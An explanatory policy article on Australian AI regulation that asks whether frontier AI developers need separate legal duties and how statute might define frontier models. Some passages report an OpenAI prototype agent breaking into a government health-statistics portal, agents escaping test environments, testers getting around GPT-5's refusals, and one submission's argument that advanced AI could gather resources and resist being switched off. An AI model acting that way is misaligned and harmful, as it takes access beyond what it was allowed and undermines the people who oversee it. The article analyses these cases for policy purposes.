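# Whether Australia should regulate frontier AI models separately, and how to define them in law

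## Frontier models and Australian AI law to December 2026

On 10 November 2026 the Australian Government announced that it would make safety and security duties compulsory for "frontier AI" companies, and that a new regulator would enforce them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train. The ministers did not say which companies or models they meant. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note published the next day, reports that the announcement contained no threshold and only described frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". How a statute could define these models therefore remains open, as does the older question of whether they need separate rules at all. Australian opinion on the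 older question is roughly divided between those who want duties specific to frontier developers, those who want one law for all high-risk AI, and those who would rely on existing laws.

The ministers' description is also relative. The cutting edge moves every few months, so a model that fits the description when a law commences may not fit it a year later. It is unclear whether the rules would then stop applying to the model's developer.

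### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is the trained core of a product, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A system is the model together with what someone builds around it, including the chat window, the standing instructions, the filters, and any tools the model can operate, such as a web browser. ChatGPT is a system, and OpenAI has replaced the models underneath it many times. People in the field call a system an agent when it can carry out a chain of actions with little human direction. The difference between model and system matters in law because thousands of systems can use the same model. A flaw in the model can affect all of them, whereas a filter that one company adds to its system protects only that company's customers.

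A developer trains a model and a deployer puts it to use. Suppose an Australian bank rents access to an American company's model and uses it to sort loan applications. The bank is the deployer. It chose the task, holds the customers' data and already answers to Australian regulators. The American company is the developer, and it may know nothing about the loans. Some firms are both (OpenAI trains models and also runs ChatGPT). Others fall in between because they adapt someone else's model for a particular trade or language. "Frontier developer" usually means a company that trains frontier models, not one that only uses or adapts them.

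A program that reads mammograms is a narrow tool, and a hospital can list most of what might go wrong, such as a missed tumour or a false alarm. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and explain a chemistry procedure, and not even its developer can list in advance everything that customers will do with it. Frontier models are a small subset of general-purpose models. One common way to identify them is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some overseas jurisdictions have written a training compute figure into their rules because a developer can estimate it before the model is finished and because more compute has tended to produce more capable models.

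Rules also differ in when they apply. Medicines law applies largely before harm occurs, since a company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a new drug, while compensation for a defective product comes afterwards. The law firm Lander & Rogers, in *Australian AI regulation*, classed Australia's current online safety laws as applying mostly after harm. The division isn't strict. Privacy law, for example, requires organisations to secure personal information before anyone steals it. The November proposals also combine the two approaches. The security controls would apply while a model is still in development, and the duty to report incidents would apply only after something has gone wrong.

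### Sorting by model and sorting by use

Legislators who want strict rules for risky AI and light rules for the rest must decide whether to identify risk by what a model can do or by what it is used for. Nearly every disagreement about frontier regulation in Australia stems from this choice.

A recruiter might use a small program that scores job applicants from their résumés and marks down everyone with a gap in employment. A law that classifies AI by use would treat this program as high-risk, because a hiring decision can do serious harm whatever the size of the model, but a law that classifies AI by model would not cover it. If a student asks one of the most powerful models in the world to tidy an essay, the first law would not treat that use as high-risk, while the second would still place duties on the model's developer that have nothing to do with the essay.

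Whether a law regulates uses or models largely determines who carries the duty. A deployer decides how a system is used, usually within Australia, so a law on uses falls on deployers and applies once they start using the system. A model's capabilities come largely from training, so a law on models falls on developers and can apply before release. Most developers of frontier models are overseas. The two laws would also need different regulators. Checking hiring software requires an understanding of discrimination and employment, while checking whether a model can carry out a cyber attack unaided requires computing staff and access to the model.

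Both approaches leave gaps. Sorting by use does not work for a model still in training, which has no deployer or settled purpose. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), a prototype OpenAI model was at that stage when it broke into an Australian health-statistics portal in June 2026. Sorting by model requires a measure of capability that a regulator can apply, and it does not help the applicants whom the recruiter's cheap program turned away.

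Lawmakers can combine the two approaches, and they sometimes blur them. In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI, with a list of those uses. According to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, the senators wanted the list to include general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, even though a model is not a use. Read literally, the recommendation would have put the student's essay under the high-risk rules because of the model involved. It makes more sense as an admission that a list of uses cannot cover general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything they might be used for.

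The Government has used both methods within a few months. Its AI consumer safety priorities, released in July 2026 and set out by the Attorney-General's Department, are mostly organised by use, covering AI in the workplace and retail prices that sellers set by monitoring their customers. One item, a digital duty of care, would apply to AI companies more generally. The November announcement instead starts with the most capable models and the companies behind them.

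### How the policy moved between 2023 and 2026

The Government has changed direction on AI-specific law twice since 2023.

- June 2023: The federal industry department published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, and asked whether existing law could deal with AI.
- January 2024: In an interim response, the Government said that it would consider mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Securiti's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a software vendor's summary of the Government's programme, also lists privacy reform and a statutory review of the Online Safety Act 2021.
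- September 2024: The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) released a proposals paper on those guardrails, a set of compulsory duties for high-risk AI, and took comments until 4 October. A Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out at the same time.
- December 2025: The National AI Plan set the guardrails aside. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the Government now favoured voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to existing laws.
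- 15 July 2026: Albanese (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI. The Prime Minister aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament early in 2027.
- 20 August 2026: Both houses of Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, claimed the idea for the Opposition and welcomed the Government's backing.
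- 10 November 2026: Four ministers, the Prime Minister among them, announced that the Australian AI Standards would include six duties for frontier companies, such as allowing independent evaluation of their models, and proposed the new regulator.
- Late November 2026: The Joint Select Committee handed down its final report, with 46 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* carried the news on 24 November, six days before the deadline.

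Lawyers saw July as the turning point. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) calls it a reversal of the earlier trajectory, which is fair as to the choice between voluntary and compulsory rules. But Albanese's July speech said little about frontier models. Its concrete commitments concerned the power, water and location of large data centres and artists' control over their work, and "frontier" came up once, in a line about attracting investment. In the accompanying media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton described a regulatory framework for large data centres and AI training. As late as 24 August, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues noted in *From patchwork to playbook* (2026) that the Prime Minister had not said whom the standards would cover, and guessed that they would apply to AI companies and data centre builders.

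The frontier duties arrived quickly in late 2026. In September the public learned of the June intrusion into the health portal. On 12 October the Joint Select Committee wrote to the Prime Minister with early advice, which included a recommendation to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported. The ministers announced the duties four weeks later, and Piper Alderman traced all six to recommendations in the committee's letter. The Government has therefore added its rules for frontier companies to a bill that it first described in terms of data centres and copyright. The short notice may help explain why the definition is missing.

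The target of regulation changed over this period. The 2024 proposals paper covered high-risk settings, the July standards covered a type of building and a type of training data, and the November announcement covered a class of company. So although policy moved from voluntary to mandatory, the compulsory rules of 2026 did not revive those proposed in 2024. After the July announcements, Lander & Rogers already considered the agenda more targeted than the guardrails had been.

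### What is law and what is only proposed

As of 4 December 2026, no Australian statute defines a frontier model or places a duty on a company because it trains one. A frontier developer that does business in Australia is subject to the same general laws as any other business. Webb and colleagues list privacy, competition and consumer protection, corporations, anti-discrimination, online safety, employment and copyright law, as well as sector-specific rules. These laws are broadly technology-neutral, so a lender that unlawfully discriminates is still liable if a model made the decision.

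The federal instruments that deal with AI by name are mostly voluntary. White & Case count three: the AI Ethics Principles of 2019, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 and the Guidance for AI Adoption of October 2025. The Government's March 2026 expectations for data centres were also guidance. A company can depart from any of these without breaking the law, unless it has contracted to follow them.

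Parliament has passed one relevant duty that has yet to start. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will impose transparency requirements on automated decision-making. The duty depends on whether a system is used to make decisions, so a simple scoring program can trigger it as easily as a frontier model can.

Australia also has a body that tests frontier models, but it cannot impose penalties. Ayres (2025), the industry minister, announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025 to carry out technical assessments, do research and work with other countries. By July 2026 it was operating and testing the most powerful models, according to Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy. That testing presumably depends on developers' agreement, because no frontier statute compels them to give access. Under the November plan, the separate regulator would impose the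 penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the Institute would keep the technical work, including the independent assessments.

The frontier duties remain a statement of policy. Mayger (2026) reported for Bloomberg on the day of the announcement, in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, that the Government was still writing the legislation. According to *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, a Swiss agency report on cash.ch, Albanese gave no start date and the bill was expected in Parliament in early 2027. No bill, exposure draft or consultation paper setting out the duties had been found by 4 December.

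The plan is backed by two sets of recommendations that differ in status. The Government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its Rapid Review, an inquiry by federal agencies into the portal incident. Acceptance can commit it to less than the headlines suggest. On criminal law, for example, the review asked agencies to consider options for reform, and a new offence would still need an Act. The Joint Select Committee's 46 recommendations do not change the law either, as Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) points out. They too use both ways of sorting. The committee wants a "proportionate, risk-based framework" for developing and deploying AI systems, and also monitoring, reporting deadlines and independent audits specifically for frontier laboratories.

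In its November note, Piper Alderman listed the definition of a "frontier AI company" first among the open questions, and named training compute, model capability and revenue as possible tests. The term is also difficult because it attaches the duties to companies, while the ministers described models. A company may train one frontier model and many less capable ones, and the announcement does not make clear whether the duties would apply only to the frontier model or to everything the company makes. The ministers also did not explain "operate in Australia", which could cover training a model here, having an office here, or only selling access to Australian customers over the internet.

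## The case for separate duties on frontier developers

The argument for separate rules does not need an exact definition of a frontier model to get started. It is about how one kind of risk arises, and it has four premises:

1. Some severe risks arise while a developer trains a model, before anyone has chosen a use for it.
2. Only the developer is in a position to find those risks and reduce them.
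3. No existing Australian regulator oversees that work.
4. Very few companies train such models, so strict rules for them cost the rest of the economy little.

If all four hold, legal duties that begin only when a bank or hospital deploys the model come too late and fall on the wrong organisation.

### Risks that begin in training

The Gradient Institute (2023), a nonprofit research body, made an early case for separate duties in its reply to the federal discussion paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. It separated application risk, which comes from using AI in a particular setting, from development risk, which exists before anyone uses the system. A narrow tool, such as a credit card fraud detector, carries only application risk. Large general-purpose models also carry development risk because their developers do not design each ability separately. New abilities appear as developers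 increase the training compute, including some that nobody predicted. Gradient's examples ranged from unscrambling words and communicating in Farsi to helping someone make a chemical weapon.

Gradient argued in a footnote that deployers could not practically keep a model away from dangerous requests. A deployer could in theory accept only prompts that someone had already tested, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table and not worth building. Gradient therefore wanted developers to show that a model poses no danger to public safety before they release it, and pointed out that Australia already regulates medicines, nuclear technology and genetically modified organisms at the source.

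That standard seems too demanding. Gradient itself argued that testing can miss a dangerous ability, and if so, no developer could show that its model has none. Many of these abilities are also useful. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help people repair it as well as attack it. The argument better supports a duty to search for dangerous abilities and guard against them, which is roughly what the Government proposed in November 2026.

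Some of the evidence comes from developers themselves. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release from the advocacy group Good Ancestors Policy, records two warnings from mid-2025. OpenAI said that GPT-5 might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and Google issued a similar warning about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Neither warning reported an actual incident.

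The second premise is only partly true. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found several ways around GPT-5's built-in refusals, so outsiders can find problems if a developer gives them access. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, British MPs found that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, and that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The MPs' report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluded that safeguards must apply during development as well as after deployment. Its findings support the Australian argument from outside Australian politics, although the MPs were also reacting to the recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments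 and accessed government systems.

The developer of a frontier model decides who else can see its risks. Reducing those risks also falls mostly to the developer, which can change the training, add safeguards or stop the training run. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors compared making Australian businesses responsible for these risks to telling motorists to install their own airbags. The comparison works for a flaw inside the model, but less well when a business connects an AI agent to its payment system without setting a spending limit.

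Sadler accepted that the Therapeutic Goods Administration should handle AI in medical devices and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority should handle AI in aircraft, but he objected that nobody was in charge of general-purpose models. In May 2026 the Government still planned to divide the work among regulators. MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) summarises a speech in which Andrew Charlton said there was no single AI regulator because AI would be in every part of the economy. The Australian AI Safety Institute would identify new risks and existing agencies would take them on. Under that arrangement, no agency was clearly responsible for a model still in training. Six months later the Government proposed a new regulator. This did not strictly contradict Charlton, because the new body would supervise one class of company and not AI in general.

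Executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House accord on frontier AI in September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The list is an imperfect count of frontier developers, since Nvidia mainly makes chips and all six companies are American, but it suggests that the number is small. The claim about cost is less certain, because many Australian businesses rent models from the few companies that strict rules would bind, and they would notice any price rise or delayed release.

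### The AI Legislation Stress Test

Good Ancestors tried to put numbers on the argument in August 2025. For its AI Legislation Stress Test, it asked 64 experts from universities, law firms and AI laboratories to assess five threats from general-purpose AI and to say whether Australian law could deal with them. The EIN Presswire release gives the headline results:

- The "vast majority" found current laws inadequate for all five threats.
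- The experts rated four of the five as either a realistic probability or likely to cause harm in Australia within five years.
- Their top policy priority was "access to dangerous capabilities", meaning models that help people to carry out cyber attacks or even build biological weapons.
- They rated the consequences of that threat as "severe", a band that Good Ancestors defined as 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic harm.
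- 42 per cent went further and chose "catastrophic", which means anything above those figures in the absence of effective regulation.

If everyone answered the question, 42 per cent is about 27 people. The severity rating is best read as a judgement of how bad the harm would be if it occurred, not as a forecast that several hundred Australians will die each year.

Good Ancestors, the advocacy body that ran the exercise, wanted an Australian AI Act that would make developers assess their models before release, and the results support that position. The experts may still be right, but the organiser's choice of threats and participants could have affected their answers. The numbers are also the experts' estimates of events with almost no history, and no one had counted deaths or losses from these threats in Australia. The experts' verdict on existing law is probably more useful, because lawyers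 and policy specialists can read the statutes now, but the release gave no exact percentage for it.

Two of the dangers the experts discussed came from agents, which may be incompetent and make things up, or may pursue goals their users never set. Jamie Freestone, a philosopher at the Australian National University who contributed to the work, described agents as "hugely unreliable, hackable, difficult to track, and cheap to use". That is a good reason to regulate agents, but such agents need not run on frontier models. The Stress Test was about general-purpose AI, and only some of its findings apply to the smaller group of models the Government now wants to regulate.

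In July 2026 Charlton argued that frontier policy has to respond to risks before the evidence for them is complete, because it may be too late to act once the evidence is undeniable. Supporters of frontier duties can use this argument to answer the complaint about missing evidence, but it could justify almost any rule. It is most convincing for duties that would produce evidence, such as testing and incident reporting, and less convincing for a power to stop a model altogether.

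### What the six duties would require

Most of the duties that ministers announced on 10 November would produce evidence. There is still no bill, so what each duty would mean in practice is partly guesswork. The Government had at one point aimed to introduce a bill by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relayed an ABC report. Piper Alderman set out the wording of the duties and most of the gaps.

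Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. That probably means protecting the model's parameters from theft, limiting what a model in training can reach over the internet, and being able to halt it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's new monitoring already lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it should not, Xinhua reported. The Government has not said whether it would prescribe particular controls or assess the ones a company chooses.

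They would also have to identify and manage the serious risks of their models. Before releasing a model, a company might test whether it can plan a cyber attack or help to grow a pathogen, and then add safeguards or hold the model back. The ministers did not say what counts as a serious risk. The White House accord could serve as a starting list. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack systems in unintended ways, but not large-scale fraud.

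Companies may find independent evaluation the hardest duty to accept. According to Piper Alderman's December note, the Joint Select Committee's final report envisaged evaluators embedded in a laboratory with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. These evaluators could presumably read internal test results and watch a training run, which people who can only query the finished model cannot do. For laboratories that train overseas, the committee suggested working through the international network of safety institutes. The Government has yet to decide how much access it wants or how it would protect trade secrets. It is also unclear whether the evaluators would be Australian AI Safety Institute staff or private auditors.

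The duty to notify the Government of incidents "rapidly" has no deadline yet, and the effect of any deadline would depend heavily on when it starts to run. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, the company had documented the intrusion by 12 August, and it emailed Services Australia on 10 September. A deadline that ran from discovery would therefore have applied only to the last month or so of the delay. The definition of an incident is also undecided. The Rapid Review of the intrusion recommended that the Government consider time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing something other than what its developer intended) as well as of cyber incidents involving agents. A company that runs billions of training and evaluation episodes could find a great deal of misaligned behaviour. If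 it had to report all of it, the regulator would receive more notices than it could handle, but letting the company choose what to report would leave the regulator relying on the company's judgement again. Kwon said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, which is helpful but doesn't settle where to set the threshold for reporting.

Each company would have to maintain and publish a safety and security framework describing how the company governs itself, which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Google's warning about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think referred to such a threshold. Publication lets outsiders compare companies, but it is less useful if a company can weaken an inconvenient framework at any time. The ministers have not said whether the regulator would approve the frameworks or whether a company that broke its own would commit an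 offence.

Finally, companies would have to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. Parliament would probably need to let a minister or the regulator make detailed rules under the Act, because amending the Act for each generation of models would be too slow. The ministers did not say who would write the updates, how much notice companies would get or whether Parliament could reject a change. This could become the most important duty for companies, because it determines what the other five will require in a few years.

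Breaching the duties would carry "significant penalties", the level of which the Government has not set, and directors or senior officers might be personally liable. Penalties give a company a reason to say as little as possible in an incident report if it expects the report to be used as evidence against it. The committee recommended limited-use protections, which would stop regulators from penalising a company using information it must give certain authorities about unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence. The November announcement did not mention these protections, but the Government has accepted a Rapid Review recommendation to explore something similar.

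The committee's first six recommendations would add detail to much of this outline. Besides penalties, monitoring, reporting deadlines, audits and the limited-use protections, they include a standing parliamentary committee on AI and more money for the AI Safety Institute. The committee also proposed early access to new models, which is not among the Government's six duties. In its October letter, it wanted companies to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, this access as a condition of training models in Australia, and the final report also recommends early access for Australian agencies. That would give the agencies time to repair their systems before a powerful model was released, but only for models that a company chose to train in Australia.

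The committee's advice gives the plan some cross-party support, since the Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and the Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, both signed the letter. It is less clear how independent this early advice was. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported one senator's concern about interference and an accusation that the Government had vetted the letter. If the accusation is right, the close match between the committee's advice and the six duties is weaker evidence of independent support for them than it appears.

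### Regulating the company's process

The duties do not specify what standard a company would have to meet. Charlton had outlined an approach in Sydney on 8 October, a month before the announcement. According to *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, he said the Government was considering assessing how well a company manages risk, without relying on a fixed list of technical threats. The state would set a standard for the company's safety process, and the company would be responsible for finding, testing, reporting and managing the risks of its own systems.

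Charlton favoured this approach because voluntary codes are often too weak when companies are under competitive pressure, and detailed rules go out of date as new models replace old ones. He compared it to the regulation of workplace safety, critical infrastructure, banking and parts of aviation. An employer, for example, must look for and deal with the hazards in its own workplace, including those that no regulation mentions. The approach suits frontier AI because developers discover a model's abilities after building it, so a statutory list would omit the dangers that nobody had predicted.

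One difficulty is that a company can follow a careful process and still tolerate too much risk, which is why the British MPs wanted ministers to decide what level of risk society should accept. The Society for Computers & Law lists the lack of defined harms and thresholds as the first of ten weaknesses in the British system. Another difficulty is that good procedures may not be enough. An aircraft manufacturer can draw on decades of crash investigations, whereas frontier developers do not yet have a reliable method for making a very capable model do what they intend. Companies could keep excellent records of a problem without knowing how to fix it. Inspectors would still learn of the problem, which is an improvement on the present position, but the standard would need some point at which a company has to stop. Neither Charlton nor the ministers have announced where that point would be.

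### Frontier duties with other rules, or without them

Most Australian supporters of frontier duties want them alongside rules for the rest of AI. Gradient wanted to leave risks from AI applications to existing regulators and general laws, updated where necessary, and to make new law only for frontier development. Charlton said in July that good policy keeps both everyday harms and frontier risks in view "without letting either one crowd out the other". The law firm Maddocks called this a two-tiered approach, with online safety and automated decisions in one tier and risks such as autonomous systems with little human oversight in the other. Good Ancestors wanted a new Act for developers but accepted that stronger existing regulation would address some risks.

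A few people want the frontier tier and almost nothing else. The clearest Australian example is *A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia*, a submission on the Government's 2024 guardrails paper that its writer, simplythought, posted on Substack. It is one person's submission, but it follows the idea further than the Government has. Simplythought believes that nearly all of the risk from AI comes from future systems more capable than people, and argues that such a system could pursue almost any goal better if it had more resources and no one could switch it off. It could therefore come into conflict with humanity whatever its developer or user intended.

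Simplythought wanted a separate Act covering only frontier systems. Developers would have to disclose large training runs, keep the ability to shut a model down, and obtain licences before training, during training and before deployment. An independent body would have to find that a catastrophe was unlikely before each licence was granted. Cost or compute could roughly mark the frontier threshold, and developers below it would face "very few, if any" restrictions. Once a frontier model had passed its checks, people could use it largely as they liked. Simplythought feared that broader rules would keep useful products out of Australia, and blamed regulation for Anthropic's delay of more than a year in offering its Claude chatbot in the European Union.

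This is a much stronger intervention than the six duties. Under the November plan a company would test, report and submit to evaluation, but the ministers did not announce a licence or say that anyone could block a model's training. If simplythought is right about the danger, reporting duties look inadequate, because a report is of little use after a catastrophe. But a licensing body would need a way to judge that catastrophe is unlikely, and simplythought concedes that no one has solved the technical problem of controlling such systems. A strict test might therefore prevent any sufficiently advanced model from getting a licence.

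The four premises support duties on frontier developers, but none of them is a reason to exempt other AI. The case for regulating only frontier developers therefore needs a fifth premise, that the harms from AI below the frontier threshold are small, shrinking or already covered. Simplythought argues that many of the harms in the 2024 paper, such as misidentifying people or wrongly flagging online posts, come from incompetent AI and should fade as systems improve, while the harms that come from capability will grow.

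This argument is right about some mistakes. It does not help with the recruiter's program that marks down applicants for gaps in employment, because that program is working as its maker intended, and a more capable one could do the same thing more thoroughly. Employers can also keep using a cheap old system for years after better ones exist. Simplythought's fallback argument is that existing legislation can largely cover non-catastrophic risks. That may be true, but it depends on what discrimination, privacy and consumer law cover, not on anything about training runs. Simplythought partly accepts this, and suggests handling other AI rules separately, with a tentative preference for the Government's second option, framework legislation that would work through existing laws.

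The two-tier version needs less support, because someone who accepts the four premises can keep the general laws that already apply to deployers and leave open whether to strengthen them. This is roughly the position Gradient reached. The premises also don't show that Australia should have a broad new law on high-risk uses.

In the frontier-only version, covering dangerous models also conflicts with regulating very few companies. The abilities that worried OpenAI and Google in 2025 belonged to that year's leading models. If the legal threshold rises as the leading models improve, models with those same abilities will drop out of the rules while remaining just as useful to someone making a weapon. Simplythought anticipated this and suggested also covering anything more powerful than the weakest system that assessors consider high-risk. But then the number of covered developers grows every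 year, and the fourth premise, that strict rules would touch very few companies, becomes less true.

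## The case for one law covering all high-risk AI

People who want a general AI law can accept that frontier models are dangerous. They object to a law that covers little else, because it would leave out cases like the recruiter's cheap program. A general law would cover both that program and the most powerful models, with duties that vary according to the risk and who can control it.

Supporters of this view also doubt that existing laws can do the job. In a submission to the Government, Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) agreed with its view that Australia's laws and enforcement systems are not fit for purpose when it comes to AI. One difficulty is deciding who is liable for a harm, because AI systems are complex and partly autonomous, according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, an article from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making.

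Australia came closest to a general law in September 2024, when the federal industry department proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. An AI Expert Group led the work, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024). One member was Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute, which a year earlier had wanted new law only for frontier development.

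### How the 2024 proposals defined high risk

Under the department's proposals paper, organisations would use six principles to assess whether a use of AI was high-risk. Five of them concern possible harm to:

- a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or something similarly significant (this includes defamation)
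- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

The sixth is the severity and extent of those harms. The department gave some borderline examples. Software that scans CVs to decide who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, and an automated roster could be if it ignored employees' caring duties. Software that fills in payroll details from existing timesheets probably would not be, and neither would facial recognition that unlocks your own phone.

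The department also asked whether people would prefer a list of high-risk uses, as in the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill of the time. A list is easier to follow, but it can catch harmless tasks in a listed field. Principles avoid that, although a business may struggle to tell whether its system counts as high-risk. The Conversation's *How Australia's new AI 'guardrails' can clean up the messy market* predicted that the principles would probably capture any system with a legal effect. Information Age's *Govt's AI regulation proposal is flawed and incomplete* complained that the department had not settled whether some uses would count as high-risk automatically. That is a little harsh on a consultation paper, but self-assessment does mean that the organisation that would have to meet the extra requirements is the first to judge whether they apply.

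Some critics thought that even a law covering all high-risk AI would be too narrow. Responding to the Government's earlier plan to confine compulsory rules to high-risk AI, the Centre for Social Impact's *Unchecked AI is a risk we can't take* warned that supposedly lower-risk systems could harm disadvantaged people too. Supporters of a single law make much the same objection to a frontier threshold, so they have to explain why their own threshold is better.

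### General-purpose models as a category of their own

The principles work when somebody knows what a system is for, so the department proposed treating general-purpose models as a separate category of high-risk AI. It reasoned that by the time a particular harm was foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent.

The department was less clear about which models it meant. It first limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but eleven pages later it proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. Its definition, adapted from the Canadian bill, included any model that people can use, or adapt for use, "for a variety of purposes", regardless of how advanced the model was. A small language model that runs on a laptop and can both translate and summarise would seem to qualify.

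The department asked for help with this. It wanted to know whether the guardrails should apply to every general-purpose model and, if not, what should mark the high-risk ones. It suggested four possible answers:

- the same principles that it proposed for known uses
- technical capability, with training compute of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as the example
- advice from a scientific panel
- advice from government.

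It also invited suggestions for other indicators and asked how the guardrails might differ between low-risk and high-risk general-purpose models. Two years before the November 2026 announcement, the Government therefore had several ways to identify a frontier model, but the announcement used none of them.

A general law can also contain a frontier tier. As the department noted, the EU's AI Act places some duties on all general-purpose models and further duties on those that pose "systemic risk". Supporters of a single law can accept tougher rules for the most capable models, provided that the same law also protects people from less capable ones.

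### The ten guardrails and three ways to enact them

An organisation that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect its systems and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test models and systems, and monitor them once they are in use
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, AI-generated content and when they are dealing with AI
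7. give people affected by a system a way to challenge its use or results
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance
10. undertake conformity assessments, which certify that it has complied.

The department wanted to divide this work between developers and deployers according to who had the information and who could change the system. The developer of a general-purpose model would test it for dangerous abilities and deal with its foreseeable uses by deployers. A deployer would assess only its own use. The developer would still control a model that a deployer rented over the internet, but a deployer that downloaded an open-weight model could alter it.

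That division is a good practical argument for a single law. A bank checking whether its loan software is biased needs some information about the training data, and the eighth guardrail would require the developer to help. Developers have not always disclosed such information. Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of a 2024 Senate committee report, cites Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which in May 2024 gave OpenAI's GPT-4 49 points out of 100, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. Developers in the index were most secretive about training data. Those scores are old, but the bank would still have this problem today. Parliament could put a similar disclosure duty in a frontier law, though ministers did not announce one in November.

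A single law might also benefit customers. The Conversation's article on the messy AI market argued that buyers often cannot tell whether an AI product works, so bad products can crowd out good ones. It described a company considering a generative AI service that would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Within 15 minutes of discussion, the company turned out to have no reliable information about the likely benefit and not to know how its own teams already used such tools. Better disclosure by sellers would help with the first problem, but the company would still need to find out how its teams used the tools.

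A drawback of the scheme was that its draft definition of a developer included anyone who adapts or combines AI models. An Australian firm that adjusted an American model for accountants might therefore have taken on a developer's duties for a model it did not train. The department recognised this problem and asked how much a deployer should be able to change a model before becoming a developer.

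The Government had three options for legislation. It could amend the existing law in each field, pass a framework Act and amend other laws to fit it, or introduce a new AI Act for the whole economy. Only the new AI Act would be one law in the full sense. The guardrails would not have replaced existing obligations under privacy, copyright, employment or consumer law.

### The Senate committee's wider line

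The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence chose the economy-wide Act. Parliament of Australia (2024) published the committee's 13 recommendations that November, and the first three set out the scope of the law:

- Recommendation 1 was for new, dedicated legislation on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, in line with the department's third option.
- Recommendation 2 was to define those uses by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of explicit examples.
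- Recommendation 3 was to make sure that the list "explicitly includes general-purpose AI models, such as large language models".

A large language model is one trained mainly on text. Elsewhere in the same report, the senators described frontier models much more narrowly, as general-purpose systems whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety and global security, but they did not use that description in Recommendation 3. The recommendation would cover the old, inexpensive model behind a shop's customer-service chatbot as well as the most capable model in the world. A definition limited to frontier models would exclude the shop's model.

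The wider definition avoids one problem with a rising frontier threshold, because the law would still cover a general-purpose model after newer models overtook it. But it would also regulate a very large number of businesses. If every large language model is high-risk, a plumber who uses one to write invoices is presumably using high-risk AI. This makes it hard to claim that strict rules would affect only a few companies.

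A submission to the 2024 consultation, summarised in *Mandatory Guardrails*, supported meaningful obligations on frontier developers but argued that one set of guardrails for all models, developers and deployers would probably regulate too much, too little, or both. Strict rules would burden the plumber with paperwork for a trivial risk, while rules light enough for the plumber would be too weak for a leading laboratory. The department said it would tailor the guardrails to each system's risk profile and each organisation's role. That answers much of the criticism, but the more the duties differ, the more the law resembles a frontier tier with separate rules for everyone else.

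Some people who worried mainly about frontier AI were content with a general law. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* treated the proposed AI Act as one way to deal with cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control over advanced systems.

### What the November 2026 duties leave out

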